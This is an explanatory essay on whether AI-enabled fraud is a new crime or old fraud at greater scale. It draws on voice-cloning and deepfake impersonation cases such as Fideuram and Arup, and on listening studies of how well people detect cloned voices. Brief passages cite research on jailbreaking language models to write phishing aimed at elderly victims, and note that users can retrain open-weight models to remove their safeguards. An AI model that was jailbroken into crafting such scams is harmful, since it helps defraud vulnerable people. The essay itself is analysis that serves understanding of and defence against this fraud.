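# Is AI-Enabled Fraud New in Kind, or Old Fraud at Greater Scale?

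## What are the parts of a fraud, and what would make one new in kind?

Fraud is the crime of getting money or property by deception. AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which generated text, voice, image or video, or an automated agent, does part of the deceiving. Criminals have had cheap synthetic speech and fluent machine conversation for only a few years, but they often use them for what look like familiar schemes, such as a message from a supposed boss, an investment that does not exist, or an urgent request for money from a lover the victim has never met. People therefore disagree about whether this is a new type of crime or an old one made cheaper to commit. If AI only multiplies an old crime, banks and police mostly need more of the controls they already run. If it has produced a different crime, some of those controls may not protect anyone, even with more funding.

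Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to synthesise new speech that sounds like them. A deepfake is generated or altered video, image or audio that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. A cloned voice can therefore be a deepfake, though people mostly use the word for faces. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, writes text and holds conversations. It can draft an email in a language the criminal does not speak and answer the victim's replies. A criminal can also use an LLM to pose as someone who never existed, whereas a cloned voice or face imitates a particular person.

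### Six steps from target to cash

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the yearly count of payment fraud by the trade body for British banks, describes a typical case. A house buyer means to send a deposit to a solicitor, but a criminal sends the buyer instructions with new account details. The table breaks this fraud into steps and shows how much of each step AI can do.

| Step | The house-deposit fraud | What AI can do |
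|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | The criminal learns who is about to buy a house | Much: software gathers and sorts facts about people |
| Making contact | A message reaches the buyer | Some: AI writes and translates, but mail services, phone networks and platforms still carry the message |
| Telling a story | "Our bank details have changed" | Much |
| Seeming to be someone trusted | The message looks or sounds like the solicitor's | Much |
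| Getting the payment | The buyer sends the deposit | Little: the bank's own systems move the money |
| Moving the money out of reach | The deposit passes through other people's accounts | Little, except in opening accounts under false identities |

The evidence is strongest for the early steps. Fred Heiding and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), tested AI on spear phishing, the use of deceptive messages tailored to one recipient. Their automated search tool found accurate and useful information about participants in 88 per cent of cases, and the emails the system then wrote drew as many clicks as emails by human experts.

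A Cambodian network used ChatGPT to help with both the story and the trust, according to an OpenAI account that the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces in *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams*. Its members ran fake dating profiles, invented investment experts and posed as police officers demanding fines. They also generated images of passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations, so the same technology helped with both the conversations and the documents.

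AI helps fraudsters much less once the victim has decided to pay. Heiding, Schneier and Arun Vishwanath, in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024), divide phishing into five phases: collecting targets, collecting information about them, creating the emails, sending them, and validating and improving them. They argue that LLMs can automate every phase, but all five come before any money moves. A bank carries out a transfer the same way whether a person or a machine deceived the victim, and somebody still has to hold the account that receives the money.

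That somebody is often a money mule, a person whose bank account receives stolen money and passes it on, such as a student who lends an account to a stranger for a fee. UK Finance recorded 12,438 mules disrupted in 2025. In a foreword to the same report, the fraud-detection firms BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe criminals using deepfakes to get past identity checks when they open accounts. Both firms sell defences against this, and they give no figures for it. If a gang is limited by its supply of usable accounts, making lies easier to produce will not by itself make it much richer.

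### Who sends the money, and to whom

Banks sort fraud by who makes the payment. In unauthorised fraud, someone other than the account holder makes it, for example a thief who shops online with stolen card details. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the account holder is tricked into making it.

UK Finance then splits APP fraud by whom the victim meant to pay. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a real person or organisation but pays a criminal instead, as the house buyer does. This category includes invoice scams, CEO fraud and two types of impersonation. In malicious payee fraud, the victim pays the intended recipient, but the goods, investment or relationship is false, as when a shopper pays a seller on social media for a motorbike that does not exist. This category consists of purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams.

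Business email compromise (BEC) is the form of this crime that targets firms. A fraudster sends a message posing as a colleague, supplier or adviser to get the firm to pay, for instance by giving a clerk "updated" bank details for a genuine invoice. In CEO fraud, a type of BEC, the fraudster poses as a senior executive. In a recent case reported in *Three People Arrested for AI-Enhanced Impersonation Fraud* (Schneier, 2026), prosecutors in New York accuse three men of using AI to imitate the voices and images of executives and lawyers between 2024 and 2026, and of taking more than $129 million from companies around the world. The supposed executive allegedly asked employees for help with a sensitive transaction, then sent them to a supposed lawyer at a large international firm, who made the request more believable and told them where to wire the money.

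AI is useful in different ways to the two families of APP fraud. Redirection requires impersonating someone the victim already trusts, and voice cloning provides a way to do this. A malicious payee usually starts as a stranger and has to earn trust through a lot of conversation, sometimes over months. We can therefore learn little about investment scams from findings about cloned voices. The two families should be considered separately, particularly as British losses fell for redirection and rose for malicious payees in 2025.

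### Old wine, or a great deal more of it

The view that technology changes the means of crime but not the crime itself is older than generative AI. In *Virtual Criminality* (2001), the criminologist Peter Grabosky responded to the worry that the internet had created a new kind of crime by arguing that most computer crime differed from ordinary crime only in its medium. He allowed that the technology, and especially its efficiency, might lack precedent, but he called the crime "fundamentally familiar".

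Grabosky reasoned from a standard principle in criminology: a crime needs a motivated offender, an opportunity, and the absence of a capable guardian, meaning anyone or anything that could prevent it. The full article, translated into Spanish by Miguel Cano Paños as *Criminalidad virtual* (2019), argues that motives such as greed, lust, revenge and the taste for adventure are ancient, but that opportunities were multiplying with every new connection, and an offender could now do harm from the other side of the world. Guardians were still necessary, and the first line of defence was still self-defence. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The nature of trust in the online world* similarly reduces online share fraud to misstating what a share is worth, spreading false information, or staging trades to lure investors. In the same way, a scam that uses a cloned executive can be reduced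 to impersonation, and one that uses a chatbot fiancé to a false promise.

The law supports the same conclusion. CircleID's *Crime vs. Cybercrime* (2005), an essay by the legal scholar Susan Brenner, identifies conduct, intent and a forbidden harm as elements of a crime in the Anglo-American tradition. A criminal who lies through a synthetic voice meets all of them in the usual way. These elements are harder to apply to a system that deceives people without anybody directing it. Marie-Helen Maras's *AI crime* (2026) puts crimes by autonomous systems in a separate category, partly because courts would struggle to decide who is accountable, but presents the category as an anticipated development.

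*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses "marginal risk" to mean the risk that a model whose weights anyone can download adds beyond what closed models or older technologies already make possible. To assess it, an analyst should name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what the model adds, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions. The paper found this analysis incomplete in six of the seven misuse studies it examined. One, on spear phishing, described the threat clearly but did not examine whether AI-written emails get past the protections already built into email services and operating systems. An email filter can catch a phishing message whoever wrote it. The method can also show that a model adds considerable risk, as the paper concluded for sexual images of real people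 made without their consent.

Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to defence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Reading social media profiles, picking out people and writing a persuasive email are not malicious in themselves, and a model given only one of these tasks cannot tell marketing from phishing. They conclude that the main defences belong downstream, in filters, browsers and staff training, much as they did against human attackers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls advanced AI transformative but still expects the pace of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. Applied to fraud, this general position would emphasise how quickly gangs, banks and customers change their habits, as well as resilience, which the paper treats as the most neglected defence.

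Others have doubted from the start that the old categories cover so much. *Dialogue and Debate*, Alan Norrie's introduction to the journal exchange that included Grabosky's article, summarised Wanda Capeller's case that the internet gives rise to new forms of criminality and calls for a new criminological paradigm. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops lists features of the internet that together favour crime, among them automation, massive scale and the way losses too small for anyone to pursue can add up. Even if the wine is old, Koops remarks, borrowing a phrase, there is now "an awful lot of wine". He thus accepts Grabosky's point about the individual offence but denies that it settles the matter.

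The argument that AI reduces the labour of fraud is a more exact version of this reply. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) observe that scammers were limited by the labour of persuading people to send money, not by the number who answered the first email. An LLM takes over that labour, so a single scammer can run hundreds or thousands of cons at once, in any language. In *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc.*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, the software engineer Manish Goregaokar says that people who thought themselves too clever for the "Nigerian prince" email could assume they were safe, but that this assumption weakens once elaborate cons take little labour to run.

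Heiding has compared AI phishing with human phishing, and his claims about AI have grown stronger. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) found that emails written with a specialised human method still deceived more people than emails by GPT-4, but that AI sometimes made tailored phishing as cheap as mass mailing. A year later, AI emails deceived about as many people as emails by human experts. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen write that LLMs are "fundamentally transforming fraud economics".

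Even that phrase is about economics. Schneier's 2026 posts likewise remark on amounts, namely the scope of the Cambodian network and how lucrative executive impersonation can be. The claim that a large enough fall in cost changes the character of the crime depends on a further prediction, that gangs will pick different victims and spend far longer on each, until knowing what scams used to look like no longer helps anyone recognise one. That is plausible, but cheaper emails do not establish it.

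### The deception, cost and control tests

Much of this disagreement comes from asking one question where there are several. Three tests pull them apart.

Under the deception test, a lie is new if it makes the victim believe something that criminals previously had no way of making people believe. A more fluent email does not change what the house buyer believes, which is that a solicitor has changed banks. A new lie would support "new in kind", because neither experience nor the usual warnings would have prepared anyone for it.

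The cost test is whether AI removes something that limited the crime, such as the need for hours of skilled talk, research on each target, or fluency in the victim's language. If the answer is yes on this test and no on the others, that supports "greater scale". More people hear the same lie, and a defence that worked before will work again, provided someone has the resources to apply it more often.

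The control test is whether AI falsifies an assumption that a control relies on. A bank that admits callers by their voice assumes that only the customer can produce that voice. A single good clone makes that assumption false, and running the same check more often doesn't help. The bank needs a different check, which is why a "yes" on this test supports "new in kind". Callback verification, which means confirming a request by contacting the supposed sender through a channel known beforehand, assumes that the criminal will not be the one who answers. Voice cloning leaves that assumption intact, because cloning a solicitor's voice doesn't let a criminal answer the solicitor's office phone.

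The border between a difference in kind and a difference in scale is still disputed, partly because people can describe the same lie at different levels of detail. "I am your director" is an old lie, but people have only recently heard it in the director's own voice. It seems cleaner to consider the voice under the control test, since recognising a familiar voice is a check that people make all day without thinking of it as one.

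A deeper difficulty is that some controls depend on fraud being costly. Goregaokar's confident email users were partly protected because nobody would spend three weeks deceiving them. Once those three weeks cost almost nothing, that defence fails, and a "yes" on the cost test becomes a "yes" on the control test. The marginal-risk approach allows for this too. As an example of a defence that may prove inadequate, Kapoor and colleagues cite police resources being overwhelmed by the volume of AI-generated child abuse material. Someone who shares Grabosky's view could fairly answer that a shortage of scammers was never much of a guardian. In each case, we can check whether more of the same control, such as extra staff or faster software, would restore the protection. If it would, scale is the better description. If only a different control would work, the crime has changed in the respect that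 matters to a defender.

The date of the evidence also matters. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) treats AI as an innovation at an early stage of its spread among cybercriminals. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing a model with the tools already available, but warns that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm will follow, since users can later retrain the model and remove its safeguards. A "no" on any of the tests in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about 2026, and the answer to the cost test probably goes out of date fastest.

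## What did AI do in the largest company impersonation cases?

A cloned voice or faked face is most useful to criminals where one person can order a very large payment, so the best-known cases of AI-enabled fraud involve companies. In one unusually well-documented case, Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, sent about €95 million to criminals in three days in February 2026. The public learned of it in September, when the Milan newspaper Corriere della Sera published a reconstruction and other outlets began to draw on a seizure decree from the Court of Milan.

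### Three days at Fideuram

On 23 February Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from somebody posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The number was not the one Molesini had for Messina. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) retells the decree's account, in which the sender's familiar tone and references convinced him anyway. The impostor said that Intesa was urgently buying an international bank in secret, and that the money had to pass through Fideuram to prevent leaks.

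In Corriere's version, the excuse was instead a technical problem that kept Intesa from acting directly. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which summarises Corriere's reconstruction, adds that the request did not look absurd because Fideuram, part of the Intesa group, manages about €450 billion. It could afford a sum close to €100 million, which was normal for an operation of that type.

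Molesini then took a call from a man who seemed to be the managing partner of the Italian office of A&O Shearman, a large international law firm. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), Molesini knew the real partner personally and recognised the voice. The real partner knew nothing about the affair. The impostor asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent a power of attorney that Intesa's top managers appeared to have signed, followed by eleven payment instructions on the firm's headed paper.

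Molesini still needed his finance department to make the transfers. The gang had already sent Fideuram's head of finance and treasury a WhatsApp message, posing as the chief executive and telling him to expect a request from Molesini for urgent and confidential transfers. When Molesini made the request, the finance head took it as confirmation of the message. Companies often involve two people in a large payment so that one can catch the other's mistake, but this protection depends on the two having separate reasons to believe the request. Here both men's reasons came from the same criminals, who had sent the finance head only a text message.

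Fideuram sent €95.18 million in eleven transfers. The first, of €4.98 million, went to a Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI, a bank in Portugal, on 23 February, the day of the first message. Six transfers to other Portuguese companies followed on 24 February, worth about €47.6 million by subtraction from the total. On 25 February, four more, worth €42.565 million together, went to a single company's account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong.

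### Where the accounts of Fideuram conflict

Corriere's reconstruction and the decree differ on some points, which neither Intesa nor Fideuram has clarified. Both declined to comment to Reuters, whose *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Molesini, who resigned in March citing personal reasons, is not under investigation.

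Accounts conflict on who first noticed the fraud. Reuters' sources say Fideuram quickly detected irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad, and il Giornale also credits the bank's internal controls. In Williams's account of the decree, Banco BPI told Fideuram on 25 February that the transactions looked suspicious, and the internal checks came afterward. Both could be true if the Portuguese warning prompted the Italian checks. The order matters because the receiving bank knew nothing of the lawyer's voice or the secret acquisition. It could judge only the payments, which perhaps looked odd because large sums were arriving in small companies' accounts, and even a perfect imitation would not have disguised that.

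The accounts also differ on how much is still missing. Reuters reports €36 million missing and roughly €53 million recovered, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unaccounted for. Il Giornale's first report has the same gap. A day later, the paper's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) put the amount recovered at €59 million, but the recoveries it lists are still €13 million in Portugal and "over 40 million" in China. The decree's figures, as Williams reports them, do add up. Fideuram recovered the whole €42.565 million from Hong Kong, and the Portuguese bank still held €13.1 million, now frozen, which leaves about €39.5 million missing. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the same loss. Williams is a second-hand source on a minor news site, but the higher figure is the better one here.

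According to the same figures, about €52.6 million, more than half of the money, went first to Portuguese companies, although the transfers are often said to have gone mainly to China and Hong Kong. Since everything sent to Hong Kong came back, all of the missing money must have gone through Portugal in the first two days. The criminals had moved it through other accounts and into cryptocurrency before anyone asked for it back. Recalls, in which the paying bank asks another bank to return money, worked for the transfers made on the day of the alarm but largely failed for those made a day or two earlier.

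By most accounts, AI's role in this case was to generate the voice on one telephone call. Reuters' sources attribute the lawyer's voice to AI, as does Corriere. Zazoom's *Una telefonata dall'ad di Intesa* (2026), a digest of a report in the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano, instead describes an artificial voice in a WhatsApp call, and its headline identifies the caller as Intesa's chief executive. There may have been two calls, or a headline writer may have merged the message from the false Messina with the call from the false lawyer. Nobody has attributed the forged papers or the messages to AI. Criminals might well have used a language model to write them, but a forger and a fluent Italian speaker could have produced them all without AI.

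### A video call in Hong Kong

The case that drew the most attention to company deepfakes happened two years earlier, in early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, seemingly from the group's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. He suspected phishing. The criminals then invited him to a video conference, where he saw what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. He went on to make 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million, to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only when he later checked with head office.

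Everyone else on the call was fake, according to the Hong Kong police. The police believed that the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from public video and audio of the executives. By their account, the figures on the screen gave instructions but had no real conversation with the employee, and the criminals then ended the meeting and continued by instant message, email and further calls. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

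Arup lost about a quarter of what left Fideuram, but AI played a larger part in the deception. The employee had already distrusted the unexpected request for secrecy and money, as staff training advises. The video call removed his doubt by appearing to confirm the message, but it was not an independent check because the people who sent the message had also arranged the call. The missing control was a call to the finance chief on a number that Arup already held.

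It is less clear whether Molesini had doubts. The strange number gave him at least one reason for them, and the lawyer called after that. In both frauds, the AI impersonation seemed to confirm a request the victim had already received in writing.

### Two false defence ministers

In early 2025, callers claiming to be Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, or his staff asked several of the country's richest business families for money, in some cases millions, to ransom journalists who they falsely said were being held captive in the Middle East. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, made two transfers of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account after hearing what L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto* describes as the minister's simulated voice. The authorities traced and blocked the money. Members of the Aleotti family, shareholders in the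 drug company Menarini, and of the Beretta family also filed complaints, according to L'Unione Sarda's *The scam in the name of Crosetto*.

The victims here were wealthy individuals rather than companies, but the case is worth including because another gang had already committed almost the same fraud without AI. Between 2015 and 2017, impostors posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked rich people, heads of companies and public figures for secret help in ransoming hostages in the Middle East. They worked mostly by telephone. For some video calls, one of them wore a custom-made silicone mask of Le Drian's face and sat in an imitation of a minister's office, with a flag and a portrait of the president. The BBC put the takings at about €55 million. The gang approached more than 150 people. Most refused, but a handful paid, including one or two who paid enormous sums.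 In 2020 a Paris court convicted two men as leaders of the scheme. One of them had already been convicted of telephone frauds from the mid-2000s, in which he posed as the heads of companies.

The gang that targeted Italians had a better imitation of the minister's voice than the earlier French impostors, but it told much the same story. In both frauds, a supposed defence minister asked wealthy people to help their country by paying to free hostages, because the state could not be seen to pay. The French impostors, who used a mask, took more than fifty times as much as Moratti sent to the later gang, and his money was recovered. The amounts aren't fully comparable, because the French impostors had about two years, while the Italian minister went public within days.

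### A call in 2019 and a book title in 2024

In the first widely reported company fraud to use a cloned voice, the caller imitated a German chief executive. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that the head of a British energy firm it did not name had sent €220,000 to a supposed Hungarian supplier that March. He thought he was speaking to his boss at the German parent company, and he recognised the slight accent and the melody of the voice. In a second call, the impostor said the parent company had reimbursed the firm. In a third, he asked for another payment. By then the reimbursement had not arrived, and the call came from an Austrian number. The Washington Post added that the British executive rang his real boss, and that the impostor tried to reach him while the two were talking. He did not send the second payment.

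Ferrari lost nothing in an attempted impersonation in July 2024. An executive received WhatsApp messages about an important acquisition from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to Reggionline, the number and profile photograph were not Vigna's usual ones, which the sender explained by saying that everything was very secret. The executive then received a call in Vigna's voice, found something about it strange and decided to check. Bloomberg reported that the voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent but also a faint metallic quality, and that the executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days before. The caller hung up.

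Until that question, the attempt on Ferrari went almost exactly as the Fideuram fraud would nineteen months later. Both involved an unfamiliar number, a secret acquisition and a voice the target knew. A flaw in the sound made the Ferrari executive suspicious, but he exposed the caller by asking for a fact that no recording of Vigna could have contained.

### The same script without a machine

Criminals were taking sums of this size from companies before voice cloning was a practical tool. FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, announced in January 2016 that it had been the target of a fraud. Somebody posing as its chief executive had emailed the finance department asking for transfers for a secret acquisition, and an employee sent about €50 million. The impostor did not need to imitate the chief executive's voice or face. FACC stopped about €11 million of the transfers. It dismissed its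 finance chief and then, in May, its chief executive.

An earlier Italian case is even more similar to Fideuram. Il Giornale lists the engineering group Maire Tecnimont, which lost about 18 million, among earlier frauds against large Italian companies. The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, described the fraud in January 2019. The head of the group's Indian subsidiary received emails from an address resembling that of the group's chief executive, then joined a series of conference calls about a confidential acquisition in China. On the calls, several people posed as the chief executive, a Swiss lawyer and others. They said the money had to come from India because regulations prevented the group from sending it from Italy. The subsidiary made three transfers to Hong Kong within about a week.

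The fraud had the same elements as the February 2026 case: a secret purchase abroad, a reason the parent company could not pay for it, a lawyer who made it seem legitimate, and money that ended up in Hong Kong. A few people did the impersonation that was done with a cloned voice at Fideuram and a faked video at Arup.

| Case | Sum the victims sent | How the impostor appeared | Grounds for saying AI was used |
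|---|---|---|---|
| FACC, 2016 | About €50 million | Emails | None; no AI alleged |
| False Le Drian, 2015–17 | About €55 million | Telephone, and a silicone mask on video | None; human impostors, convicted in court |
| Maire Tecnimont, 2018 | About 18 million | Emails and staged conference calls | None; no AI alleged |
| British energy firm, 2019 | €220,000 | Telephone | The insurer's opinion |
| Arup, 2024 | About $25 million | Message, then video conference | Police account, confirmed by the company |
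| Ferrari, 2024 | Nothing | WhatsApp, then a call | The target's impression of the voice |
| False Crosetto, 2025 | Just under €1 million | Telephone | Victims' accounts |
| Fideuram, 2026 | €95.18 million | WhatsApp, a call and forged papers | Unnamed sources and press reconstruction |

### How anyone knows that a voice was synthetic

The evidence for the table's last column is weaker than the headlines suggest. In the energy firm's case, the claim that the voice was cloned came from Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at Euler Hermes, the insurer that covered the loss. Kirsch believed that the criminals had used commercial voice software. He had tried such a product on his own voice and found the result convincing. His test showed that cloning a voice was possible, but not that the caller in March 2019 had done it.

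Most attributions to AI infer that a machine made the call because the victim recognised the voice and the real person denies calling. But the caller could also have been a human mimic, or an impostor whose voice was close enough, on a compressed line, to convince a listener who already expected to hear his boss. The gang that impersonated Le Drian fooled people over the telephone for months with ordinary acting. A cloned voice is also a less embarrassing explanation than credulity for anyone who has sent the money, and a better story for a newspaper. The Fideuram account is still fairly plausible, because Molesini knew the lawyer, and senior lawyers speak in public often enough to leave recordings, which Il Post names as the usual raw material for a clone.

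Better evidence would be a recording that specialists could examine, voice samples or software on a suspect's computer, or a confession. Ordinary telephone and WhatsApp calls are not recorded unless somebody records them, and neither Reuters nor Il Post nor il Giornale mentions a recording in the Fideuram case. Investigators reached their one known suspect through the cryptocurrency trail, and Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e voce replicata con Ia* (2026) warns that the name in their file may belong to a false identity. A trial could therefore establish who received the money without showing how the gang made the voice.

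Prosecutors in most countries have little reason to prove that a voice was AI-generated, since deceiving someone out of money is fraud either way. Italy is a partial exception because a law in force since October 2025 lets courts increase a sentence when an offender has used AI as an insidious means of committing a crime. A prosecutor in Milan may therefore have reason to seek that proof.

Two other Milan investigations show how quickly the press can label a fraud as AI-enabled. In May 2026 a manager at another bank authorised transfers of about €24 million, and a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Il Giornale reports that cloned voices were central to both frauds. Businessonline.it's *Dopo i presidenti di Banca Intesa e Fideuram, altra 2 banche truffate* (2026) is more careful. It says the €24 million fraud used messages from an email account that seemed to belong to a colleague, and notes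 that not every source attributes a cloned voice to each fraud. If that description is complete, the second-largest of the three Milan cases was an email impersonation like the FACC fraud, and the press added the AI. The three inquiries have no established link.

AI use can also go unrecorded. Victims have no way to notice that a language model wrote a message, so some of the frauds since 2023 in the "no AI alleged" class probably involved one. A clone that nobody suspects is recorded as an ordinary impersonation. The evidence of AI use is strongest in the Arup case, because a mimic can sound like a finance director, but no group of actors would happen to look like half a dozen of an employee's colleagues.

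### What an able human impostor could not have done

By the deception test, which is based on what the victim came to believe, the Fideuram fraud was old. The victim believed that the parent company's chief executive wanted money sent abroad quickly and quietly for an acquisition. FACC's employee believed the same thing in 2016, as did the head of Maire Tecnimont's Indian subsidiary in 2018. Molesini's message also came with warning signs that fraud training has listed for years: an unfamiliar number, urgency, secrecy and new payees.

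The sums also show that a theft of this size does not require a synthetic voice. FACC sent more than half as much as Fideuram in response to emails, and the Le Drian gang took a comparable amount using a rubber mask. Nobody can work out from eight famous cases how much more often a cloned voice succeeds, because companies seldom announce failed attempts, and the one on Ferrari reached the press only through a leak.

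The one part a human impostor would have struggled with was playing the lawyer at Fideuram. The Swiss lawyer in the Maire Tecnimont calls only had to sound like a lawyer, but the one at Fideuram had to sound like a particular man to somebody who knew him. Without AI, a gang would have needed a gifted mimic who spoke the right language and was willing to commit a serious crime, and then another mimic for the next victim. So most gangs impersonated people the victim didn't know, or kept to writing. With a voice clone, a gang can imitate whoever the victim trusts most, as long as recordings exist. Imitating a known voice was possible before, as the silicone mask was, but it was so rare and awkward that few people ever had to guard against it. This is a large change, and it belongs mainly under the cost test and the control test, because it undermines the habit of treating a known voice as proof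 of identity.

It is harder to say whether the call made a difference at Fideuram. Without it, the gang still had the message from Messina, the power of attorney, the headed paper and the message to the finance head. FACC paid after receiving less than that. Williams, following the decree, calls the message to the finance head the decisive confirmation, and that message was plain text. But Corriere's reconstruction treats the recognised voice as central, and a chairman contacted from an unknown number had more need of reassurance than FACC's clerk seems to have felt.

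Of these cases, Arup comes closest to a new kind of fraud. An employee who already suspected a fraud changed his mind because he saw several people he recognised together on a screen. Earlier gangs could not have produced that, because a mask shows only one face at a time and is convincing only on a short call over a poor connection. Whether the lie was new depends on how it is described. "I saw my finance director and my colleagues agree to this" can reasonably be called new, but "my finance director wants a secret payment" is the same lie as the FACC email, with better evidence. That evidence would not have mattered if the employee had called the finance director before the first of the fifteen transfers instead of after the last.

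## Can people recognise a cloned voice or a faked face?

Fideuram's chairman trusted what sounded like a lawyer's voice, and an Arup employee trusted what looked like a video call with colleagues. Most people trust calls from home in the same way. Psychologists have tested several times how well people can tell real voices and faces from AI imitations.

### How software copies a voice

Voice-cloning software has two main parts, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025). An encoder turns a recording into a compact numerical description of the speaker's voice, and a decoder generates new speech to fit that description. The decoder can work from typed text or, in what engineers call voice conversion, from a recording of somebody else talking.

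Voice conversion is some 65 years older than today's deepfakes, according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023). The big change came around 2023, when a good copy began to need far less recorded speech. Developers used to train a model on many recordings of one speaker. Newer models have already learned from a great many voices, so they can imitate an unfamiliar one from a few seconds or minutes of speech. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the security firm McAfee got an 85 per cent match from three seconds. McAfee sells protection against scams, and a match score does not show that the clone would fool the speaker's family. Voice-cloning tools are easy to access, though. In 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports found that four of six popular products let its researchers copy a voice from public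 audio, with no check on consent beyond a ticked box.

A criminal who prepares the audio in advance can generate a sentence several times and play the best version. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) cites a 40-second recording of this kind from January 2024, in which President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary. But a caller can't use a recording to answer an unexpected question. To hold a conversation, he can speak through software that converts his voice into the cloned one, or give a speech generator replies that he or a language model has written. Either way, he must produce the speech before the silence becomes awkward, and he can't discard a bad version.

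Live voice conversion also copies less of a person than it seems to, because it changes the sound of the speech but not the words. *When voices can be cloned*, a 2026 paper about singers, distinguishes timbre, which current models reproduce well under controlled conditions, from phrasing and expressive timing, which are not necessarily copied with it. A caller using a grandson's voice presumably still pauses and argues like himself. He also knows only what he has found out about the family, and a similar gap in knowledge led the Ferrari caller to hang up when asked for a book title.

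Delay is probably the weaker obstacle by now. The British phone company O2 has released Daisy, an AI agent that wastes phone scammers' time by talking to them (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*). Daisy doesn't copy a particular person's voice, but it holds live conversations in a synthetic one.

### What it means to spot 73 per cent of fakes

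*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the earlier large listening tests, with 529 people fluent in English or Mandarin. One group of 260 heard twenty clips each, one at a time, and judged whether each voice was a real woman's or a synthetic copy of it. They could replay the clips as often as they liked, and they identified 73 per cent of the fakes.

That figure means little by itself. Suppose a test has 100 clips, 50 of them fake. A listener who guesses by tossing a coin will get about 50 right, which is the chance level. A listener who answers "fake" every time will catch every fake but still get only 50 right. This is response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the clip sounds like. To judge a listener's skill, a researcher also needs to know how often that person calls a real voice fake.

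The people in Mai's test heard 2,522 fake clips and called 1,841 of them fake, or 73 per cent. They also called 837 of the 2,598 real clips fake, or 32 per cent. Psychologists separate skill from bias with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). They convert each rate into the point on the bell curve below which that share of the area lies, then take the distance between the two points. Here the points are 0.61 and −0.46, so d′ is about 1.1. Someone who can't tell real from fake calls both "fake" equally often and has a d′ of zero.

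The other participants heard real and synthetic versions of the same sentence and picked out the fake 86 per cent of the time. People answering a phone call don't have a real recording of the same words for comparison.

### Better clones, worse listeners

Mai's fakes came from models trained on one speaker per language. Barrington and colleagues cloned 220 members of the public with a commercial service, using only two recordings of each. In their first experiment, 304 people heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. They mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener confused them in only 11 per cent of pairs, so listeners were not simply answering "same" every time.

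Another 300 people heard single clips and said whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4 per cent of the real voices and 60.8 per cent of the clones.

Lavan and colleagues gave the software better material, about four minutes of speech from each of 40 people. They removed breaths and background noise from every clip, real and cloned, and regenerated any clone that had obvious flaws, as a careful criminal might. Fifty listeners judged 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real voices to be human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment the figures were 70 and 72 per cent.

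| Experiment | Clones recognised as synthetic | Real voices recognised as real | d′, from these two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | 73% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Barrington and colleagues, single clips | 61% | 67% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 42% | 62% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test | 30% | 72% | 0.1 |

Better software probably explains only some of this fall. Barrington's and Lavan's teams used the same company's quick cloning function, so much of the gap between their results may come from longer samples and cleaner clips. A criminal working from a few seconds of a teenager's video would get clones closer to Barrington's. But Lavan's team collected its data in October 2024, and one deepfake researcher whom Arshad quotes has since written that voice cloning has crossed the "indistinguishable threshold".

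Good fakes also make people doubt real voices. Lavan's team played the same 40 human recordings to different groups. Listeners labelled 81 per cent of these recordings as human when the other clips were generic AI voices, which sounded less natural, and 62 per cent when the other clips were clones.

### Faces, mimics and training

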